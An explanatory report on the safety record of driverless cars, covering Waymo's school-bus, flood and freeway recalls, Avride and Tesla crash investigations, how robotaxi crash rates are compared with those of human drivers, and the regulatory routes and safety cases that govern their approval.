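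The fault affected the software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Those dates suggest that an update introduced it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Waymo had updated every car by 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. This kind of recall formally records a defect and its remedy, and no car has to go back to a workshop.

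The problem continued after the update. The NTSB is investigating another incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, and similar ones involving the same district's buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's explanation that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

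The update may still have reduced the number of incidents. The faulty versions ran for about three months before Waymo replaced them, and the query came nearly a year after that. If the update had halved the monthly number of incidents, two-thirds of all the incidents would still have come after it. School districts and reporters were also watching more closely by then. But halving the number would be a poor result for a rule that protects children. NHTSA now wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

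### Flooded streets and the child in Santa Monica

In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. According to NHTSA, a recall that month covered Waymo cars that might slow for a flooded lane without stopping, and a car can lose control in deep water. The recall included both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, so the newer equipment had not fixed the problem.

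Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, but stopping for every puddle on a fast road would create a different hazard. The software therefore has to judge how deep the water is, which is hard to do from the surface alone.

NHTSA opened an investigation after a self-driving car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The collision alone does not show that the car made an error, because a child can run out too close to a car for braking to prevent contact. Investigators have to establish when the car could first have detected the child, when it braked and how fast it was going beforehand.

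A car's speed before it starts to react may matter more than its reaction time. For example, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 8.4 metres to stop from 20 mph but only 5.2 metres from 15 mph. If a child appears 6 metres ahead, only the slower car stops in time. A car could therefore react faster than any human and still have approached the school too fast. Investigators should ask whether a careful driver would already have slowed down there at that time of day.

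### Freeway work zones and police

Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove onto closed ramps and into construction zones in Arizona and California. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up as it approached a work zone with signs and lights. Police chased it until it left the freeway. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, issued a recall in June, and resumed the rides in July.

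The incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280 came about four months later, and the DMV imposed its freeway ban within a week. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes a department spokesman as saying that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. The department told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed the May incidents.

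Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept after more than a dozen incursions, a recall, and then three cars in the same closure.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Before the ban ends, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. By 18 November the DMV had given no date for a decision. Koopman told the New York Times that the order was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV. He added that airport access gives Waymo a strong commercial reason to return to freeways.

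In the cases involving school buses, closed work zones and the police traffic break, the lane ahead may be physically clear. The lane beside a stopped bus is often empty, a closed freeway lane can run on for hundreds of metres past the last cone, and police clear the road in front of a traffic break. A car that only avoids obstacles would carry on. Cars should stop in these cases because an instruction temporarily overrides the map, the lane markings and the speed limit.

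Such instructions vary far more than traffic lights do. Road crews lay out cones differently at each site and move them during the night. An officer may wave, shout or weave a patrol car across the lanes. Human drivers sometimes misread these signals too, but they can usually guess what a worker or an officer wants. Training the software on the latest layout does not ensure that it can handle the next one, which may be why problems recurred after Waymo's corrections.

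### Avride and Tesla

Avride, a smaller company that tests in Texas, had many crashes even with a safety monitor in the driver's seat ready to take over. NHTSA opened an investigation into the company on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 such crashes in Dallas and Austin, according to The Machine Record, a register that summarises federal documents and news reports. The cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash caused a minor injury.

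NHTSA said the behaviour might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen. In August it recalled 223 vehicles because older software might change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance. All of them were due to have the new version by the end of the month. The monitors may have prevented other crashes, which would not appear in the 16 reports. But a person in the driver's seat does not make poor lane changes safe, especially when the car swerves with little warning.

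Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, has had several crashes, but little information is public about the more serious ones. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* sorts eight federal crash reports into two groups of four. AutoGuide says it wrote the article with AI and its editors then revised it, so some details may be wrong.

Four of the crashes involved the robotaxi service in Austin. All four happened at 5 mph or less, and none caused injuries. In one, the car drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a car park, and in another it crossed a pavement and dropped off a kerb with a passenger aboard. The other four involved prototypes with test drivers. One hit a passenger car in Philadelphia at 53 mph, and two others caused minor injuries.

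Tesla redacted the written accounts of all four test-driver crashes as confidential business information. The remaining fields give the place, the speed and the type of object, but not whether the Tesla turned into another car's path or another driver ran a red light. Engineers outside the company therefore can't tell whether the crashes share a cause, or whether other developers should check for the same fault. A plain description of how the vehicles moved would rarely reveal a legitimate company secret.

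NHTSA is also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. AutoSpies, a car news site, reports that the agency confirmed the review on 9 October 2026. The evidence is one complaint to the agency, three social media reports and three videos from the petitioner. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. The allegation should be easy to test, because Tesla's cars record their speed and the limits are public.

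### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them. The school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which could make the same mistake in the same circumstances. When a human driver passes a stopped school bus, we learn little about whether the next driver will. The three Waymo cars that entered the closure on Route 101 probably repeated one error rather than making three separate ones. Human drivers sometimes follow each other past cones too, but a few usually notice.

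Sharing also means that one event can affect many cars at once. CBS News reports that Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Many stationary cars across a city can delay fire engines and ambulances, which is more serious than the nuisance of one car stopped at a dark junction. A fleet's average crash rate doesn't show whether failures cluster in this way.

Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo updated how its whole fleet handles school buses within two weeks of the new release, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But a bad update spreads just as fast. Judging by the dates in the school-bus recall, an ordinary software release appears to have introduced the fault to the fleet.

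A developer can reduce this danger by trying new software in a few cars before installing it in the rest, though the trial may miss rare faults. Waymo's cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, or about 550,000 a day, so 5% of them would drive about 27,500 miles a day. A fault that appears once in a million miles would take 36 days, on average, to appear in those cars. Cruise estimated that a fault like the one behind the dragging appears once in 10 to 100 million miles, so it would take between one and ten years to appear.

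## Are self-driving cars safer than human drivers?

On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's driverless cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The known flaws in the comparison are too small to account for the difference. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and there is hardly any for freeways or other companies.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash and mileage data online and updates them as federal crash reports come out. The latest release as of late November 2026 covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

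| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The interval is the range of reductions that fits the data, allowing for chance. Waymo shows its own intervals only in charts, so the ones here are calculated from its crash counts, treating the human figure as exact.

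Three serious crashes is a very small number, so reclassifying a few cases would noticeably change the result. Waymo takes the severity of each crash from police reports and marks it as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. For serious injuries, the interval ran from 39% to 99% fewer than the human benchmark. Data from later miles has mostly raised the lower end of that interval.

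Waymo's results have stayed steady across its later releases. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports a 92% reduction in serious crashes in the release covering about 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million, while the reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%. Each release includes all the earlier miles, so the later results don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

The next table divides the injury crashes by type.

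| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
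| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes are Waymo's weakest category and make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The interval for the reduction in these crashes, calculated as before, is 36% to 58%. The category includes crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do little to prevent.

In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used federal crash reports from all American operators to determine which vehicle hit the other. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

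A car that often brakes unnecessarily could cause rear-end crashes that look like the other driver's fault. Jang found no sign of this. Driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers. This is weak evidence because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Raw crash counts make driverless cars look worse than they are. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even very light collisions to the federal regulator, while human drivers seldom tell the police about a scratched bumper. The damage thresholds for reporting are now closer, but companies are still more likely than human drivers to report every crash that qualifies. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.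 Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which both sets of records capture better.

To calculate human crash rates, Waymo's researchers use police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates from the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, provides separate freeway benchmarks for future comparisons. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to use them yet, and it will add miles more slowly because California has banned its cars from freeways.

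NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's researchers raise the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for this. They don't correct the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those two comparisons a little unfair to Waymo.

The researchers also adjust for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs. If residents do a quarter of their driving in the centre, they average 3 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving there, the right benchmark is 5, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of driving.

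The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a company's records contain only its own cars' miles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that owned one of the cars would record the second rate. National figures for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash rate as the benchmark makes a robotaxi fleet look over 70% worse.

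Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are higher late at night and that it can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for this, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the car may have contributed to them, and police records leave out the same kind of crash for human drivers.

The choices in the benchmark affect the result, but none of them reverses it. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. San Francisco has the highest human rate, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, and accounts for more than half of the expected crashes. If the San Francisco rate were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would still be about 76%. The whole benchmark would have to be more than five times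 too high to erase the difference.

The uncertainty does affect a stronger claim by Waymo, which wrote in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury because of its cars. That number is the difference between the 1,024 crashes expected and the 183 that happened. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be about 513. The true number may well be in the hundreds, but the method can't establish that 841 is a minimum.

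### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. For example, they counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

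The researchers kept only 22% of 736 crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. The Waymos had driven about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% if chance in the number of Waymo crashes is the only source of error.

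Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81% in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own 82%. The agreement is reassuring because they used a different method to make the records comparable. But they still depended on Waymo for its mileage and crash reports, so they could not have detected a crash that the company failed to report. Waymo has a strong reason to report crashes, since NHTSA can investigate and penalise it, and an injured person or a police officer would often know about the crash too.

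The results differed sharply between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes count as reportable. This is plausible, since Waymo's data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, and whether someone was hurt is less open to interpretation than whether minor damage should be reported to the police.

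Judging which crashes are reportable is the weakest step in the institute's method. Jang had an AI model sort the same kind of crash reports using a written rule. The model classed 27% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 22%. If the number of Waymo crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%.

Jang also found that tows can be a misleading sign of a severe crash. Of 2,450 crashes, 791 required a tow for only the self-driving car and 159 for the other vehicle. Companies tow a robotaxi whenever it can't resume driving by itself, perhaps because of a broken sensor, even if the damage is slight. A study that counted every tow would therefore exaggerate the severity of these crashes.

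Insurance claims provide another check, and they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). These were liability claims, which people bring against the party they hold responsible. The comparison isn't fully independent either, because Waymo worked on it with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

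Swiss Re's results also help to answer the objection that Waymo's cars are newer than most and have better brakes and safety features. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. The results imply that people in newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average driver, which explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

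### What the average leaves out

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, speeding, exhausted or looking at a phone. A careful, sober driver has a much lower crash rate, so a robotaxi could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful, sober one. Streetsblog NYC argues that human drivers are far too low a standard.

Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober or attentively. For its internal tests, it uses a simulated driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary car trips with robotaxis would reduce injuries, but not for a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home.

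A rough calculation suggests that even careful drivers may have more injury crashes per mile than Waymo's cars. Suppose impaired and reckless driving causes half of all injury crashes but accounts for almost no miles. Everyone else would then have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64% lower. The 50% share is an assumption, and an exceptionally careful driver might do better than the average for this group.

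Waymo's cars also often drive empty, which reduces injuries without making the driving any better. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In a sample of the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with a driverless car carrying a passenger, and 66% of those with a human driver. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in per-crash injury rates between driverless cars and human drivers.

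Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82% below the human benchmark. This is a strong reply, but empty cars could still lower the injury figure. Jang's figures imply that if every Waymo had carried a passenger, injury crashes would have been about 1.6 times as common, or about 1.05 per million miles. That would still be 72% below the human benchmark. Jang had only 167 driverless crashes for this comparison, so the estimate is rough.

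Empty miles also affect how many crashes a city should expect. A robotaxi may have to drive several miles empty to reach a passenger, while people who drive themselves don't add those miles. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, as Hubbard's analysis of California data suggests, its cars have about 1.35 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger aboard, which is 64% below the human rate. Taxis with human drivers also cover empty miles, so the 82% figure may be fairer when a robotaxi replaces a taxi.

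Crash statistics don't include dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Ahmed Banafa of San José State University made this criticism of the institute's study, according to Webull. A car that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed freeway lane usually hits nobody, so these two known Waymo failures have little effect on the crash rate. Crash statistics also miss this behaviour in human drivers, who pass stopped school buses too. But a robotaxi's mistakes can recur across a whole fleet, and counting crashes is a slow way to discover them.

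An average over 271 million miles can also hide a recent decline in safety. Suppose Waymo's rate had been steady at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles until March 2026, and a bad software update then doubled it for three months. If the cars drove 50 million miles in those months, the overall rate would be 0.80, and Waymo could still report 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Quarterly figures would show the change much sooner. Waymo says it combines its software releases because dividing the miles leaves too few crashes for firm conclusions. That is true for serious-injury crashes but hardly for injury crashes overall, which now number more than 30 in a typical quarter.

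### Have the cars reduced deaths?

There is not yet enough evidence to tell. Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, but only a handful of fatal ones.

At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell onto the road, where a passenger car hit him and drove off, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

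Neither account suggests that the Waymo was mainly at fault. In San Francisco, it was standing still. In the other crash, the motorcyclist hit the Waymo, and a human driver then hit the motorcyclist. But investigators would need to know how suddenly the Waymo had slowed down before they could rule out that it contributed to the crash.

There may have been more than two fatal crashes. But Waymo's data contain only three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so its five-city comparison can include at most three fatal crashes, not counting any for which Waymo lacks the police report.

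The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how many miles a fleet would need to show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers. It used the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that a fleet with no deaths is better than average, this chance must be no more than 5%:

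e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A single death raises the requirement. The chance of at most one death is (1 + λn)·e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 4.74. The table extends the calculation to three deaths. Its last column assumes that Waymo keeps adding 50 million miles a quarter and has no further deaths.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed (millions) | When Waymo would reach them |
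|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | July 2026 |
| 1 | 435 | Spring 2027 |
| 2 | 578 | Early 2028 |
| 3 | 711 | Autumn 2028 |

At the average human rate, a fleet would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Two deaths are therefore roughly what we would expect if the cars were no safer than average, though a much safer fleet might also have two deaths through bad luck. The 95% interval for two deaths runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, or from less than a tenth of the human rate to nearly two and a half times as high.

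Excluding the two deaths because human drivers or riders seem to have caused them would be fair only if the human average also excluded deaths that the driver being counted did nothing to cause. If excluding those deaths halved the human rate, a fleet that caused no deaths would need to drive 550 million miles, instead of 275 million, to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

RAND's national rate is also an imperfect benchmark for Waymo. It counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas a death counts against Waymo whenever one of its cars was involved. This difference makes Waymo look worse than it should. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, where speeds are higher, and a fair rate for city streets could be quite different.

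The figures for serious injuries are the best available reason to expect fewer deaths. Fatal crashes and serious-injury crashes have similar causes, so a car that has 95% fewer of the two combined probably has fewer fatal ones too. Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled past fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. According to Waymo, the software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because Waymo ran the simulation itself and a simulation of past human crashes can't include new kinds of mistakes that only a machine would make.

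Rare but severe failures are the main reason to doubt that self-driving cars are safer. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have said the data are limited because catastrophic crashes are rare. A fleet with a fault as rare as the one behind Cruise's dragging crash could have an excellent injury record for years before the fault killed someone.

### Why Waymo's record doesn't transfer

Almost all the evidence for the safety of driverless cars is about Waymo. IIHS reports that other companies don't volunteer their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The institute's sample included 50 reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Amazon's Zoox. If Zoox's 10 crashes occurred over about 2.5 million miles, its crash rate would match the human average. Over 1 million miles, its rate would be more than twice the human average, and over 10 million, it would be much lower.

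Studies that seem to cover the whole self-driving industry may cover almost only Waymo. Jang found that in crash reports for driverless cars, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the reports marked "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

Two companies' self-driving cars can have very different crash records in the same city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber's human drivers, test cars with safety drivers, and the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The exact rates are imprecise because Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles and Cruise about 750,000. Still, a difference is unsurprising, since each company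 had its own sensors, software and rules for what a car should do after a collision.

No comparable figures exist for driverless services in China, such as Baidu's Apollo Go. The federal reports that American researchers use cover only crashes in the United States. A company could publish its own crash count, but to compare it with human driving, outsiders would also need the mileage, a definition of a crash, and police or insurance data for human drivers on the same streets.

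Waymo's record may not hold in new conditions. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get little snow, so the comparison doesn't cover snowy roads. In July 2026 the company announced plans for driverless service in Denver, where snow is common, and it is preparing to enter London, where people drive on the left. Waymo says it is also moving its system to a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Much of the software will carry over, and so may much of its safety, but someone has to check this with new data. Results from Austin suggest that this can take a while. The institute's small sample there showed no benefit, while Waymo's later data, from 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

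Most of the automated miles in Tesla's cars come from driver assistance, with a human supervising, so the crash rate for those miles measures the person and the software together. A low rate doesn't show that the software could drive alone, because the driver may have prevented crashes by correcting its mistakes. Waymo's low rate doesn't show that driver assistance is safe either, because driver assistance also depends on a human supervisor who may stop paying attention.

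Crash comparisons for driver assistance are also easy to distort, because people choose when to switch it on. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in the city and 1 on the freeway, and drive equally far on each, for an average of 2.5. Suppose also that a driver-assistance system used only on the freeway has 1.5 crashes per million miles. Its maker could truthfully advertise 40% fewer crashes per mile than the average driver, even though the system has 50% more than people driving themselves on the freeway.

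## Who decides that a machine is safe enough, and who answers for the harm?

The maker is usually the first to decide whether a machine is safe enough. In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicle meets the federal standards, and most robot manufacturers in Europe certify their own machines too. In California and in Europe, a company needs a permit or an approval from an outside authority before its driverless cars can carry passengers. After an injury, courts and insurers decide who pays, often years later.

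### Four routes to permission

| Route | Who judges before use | What they judge | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for cars | The manufacturer | Whether the vehicle meets equipment and crash standards | Investigation, recall |
| California permits | The state's DMV | Test miles and a safety case | Restriction, suspension, loss of the permit |
| EU and UN type approval | A national approval authority | The design, the tests and the maker's safety management | Recall, loss of the approval |
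| Industrial robots | The maker, the installer and the employer | The risks of the robot and of the workplace | Inspection, fines, recall |

NHTSA sets performance standards for vehicles, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates if a certified vehicle appears to fall short. The standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights, but none specifies how well an automated driving system must drive. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore comply with every federal standard and still drive past a stopped school bus.

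Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. The company began carrying passengers in it in Austin on 3 September 2026, and the next day NHTSA opened an audit query into how Tesla had certified the car. The query covers about 1,000 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). NHTSA wants to know, among other things, whether Tesla had concluded that some standards don't apply to an automated vehicle.

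That conclusion would have some logic, since a rule about brake pedals has little purpose in a car without a driver. But a manufacturer that decides for itself which standards apply could exempt itself from many of them. NHTSA is already rewriting eight sets of rules, including those on brake pedals, wipers and mirrors, and says the existing ones stay in force until it has finished. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla and the Trump administration both want to clear these barriers and may disagree only about the pace. The inquiry concerns certification, so its result will not show whether the Cybercab drives well.

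Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. The minimum for each phase is 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

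The 50,000-mile requirement is easy for cars to meet. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so an equally safe system would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. A test of that length can reveal a clumsy system, but it is too short to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case that the company must also submit.

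Under type approval, an authority examines the design and tests the vehicle before anyone can sell it. The EU has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022, but caps registrations at 1,500 of each type a year. The cap slows the industry, but it also limits how many cars an undiscovered fault can affect. The European Commission began to lift the limit in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h.

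The tests for these parking systems include an object placed just behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies that size. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing, but even under type approval the manufacturer still makes some of the important choices.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators and other tests are credible, record safety data in the car and keep reporting on its performance after release. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

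The forum produced two legal texts. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, including the EU members, Britain and Japan. The other is a technical regulation that countries outside that agreement, such as the United States and China, can write into their own law. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which may refer to the second text. The United Nations (2026) gave governments six months from 30 July to object to the type-approval regulation. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

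Britain is building its own system around the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government will authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company must answer for how it drives. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the whole Act to apply from late 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026), the part on permits for driverless passenger services came into force early, on 15 May 2026, so that pilot services could begin.

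Usually, no authority approves an industrial robot's finished installation. The manufacturer assesses the arm, the installer assesses the arm with its tool and fence, and the employer assesses the job. Each knows something the others don't, which is a good reason to involve all three, but dividing the work also lets each assume that another has dealt with a danger. For example, the maker of a palletiser can supply a lockable switch, but only the employer can make sure that workers lock it.

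### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The draft UN rules relied on safety cases instead of setting a single pass mark, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

UL 4600 is the best-known standard for autonomous vehicles' safety cases. The American standards organisation UL published it in 2020, and Koopman helped to write it. It lists topics that the developer has to address, from sensor faults and maintenance to pedestrian behaviour, and it requires an independent assessment. A developer can't leave out a topic without arguing that it doesn't matter for its vehicle. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test.

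Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars never drive past a school bus that is signalling. The company argues for this by breaking the claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and then has to find evidence for each.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the flashing lights in time to stop | Recorded approaches in rain, glare and darkness | One district's buses have lights of a different design |
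| The car stays stopped until the lights go off | Track tests and simulations with long waits and impatient traffic behind | Another rule, such as making way for priority vehicles, overrides this one |
| The company learns of any failure quickly | An agreement with school districts to share video from the buses | Nobody reviews the video unless a child is hurt |

The assessor's job is to look for weaknesses in this argument. Suppose the company supports the second claim with 3,000 encounters with signalling buses and no violations. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one violation per 1,000 encounters. At that rate, a fleet that meets 500 such buses a day would illegally pass one every two days on average. The company needs many more encounters or a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of every rule that could make a stopped car move.

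Under UL 4600, the developer also chooses measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in use. Here, a single illegal pass is enough to show that the claim is false. The developer then has to correct the argument as well as the software, because the evidence for the claim was less convincing than it had looked.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the company that wants to sell the machine writes them. Safety cases have already failed in other industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. A safety case is most useful when the people writing it look hard for reasons they might be wrong, and an outsider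 with access to the data checks whether they did.

### How safe is safe enough?

A safety case still needs a standard for "acceptably safe". The easiest standard to defend with arithmetic is that the machine should be safer than the average human driver. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths, and reduce those deaths by 20%. Each year of delay would then mean 800 more deaths.

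In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled many possible futures and found that releasing self-driving cars when they were only 10% safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Much of the gain came from starting earlier and letting the cars improve in use.

The argument against delay depends on knowing that the cars are safer. Showing from deaths alone that a fleet is 10% safer would take roughly 55 billion miles, more than 250 years of driving at Waymo's present pace, so nobody could apply that test before release. Delay also leads to fewer deaths if robotaxis mostly replace bus rides, and an early disaster could set the technology back by years. Cruise's driverless service never recovered from the crash in San Francisco. The deaths caused by delay are therefore a strong argument for releasing a system with a record like Waymo's,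 but a weak one for releasing a newcomer's system, whose benefit is still a forecast.

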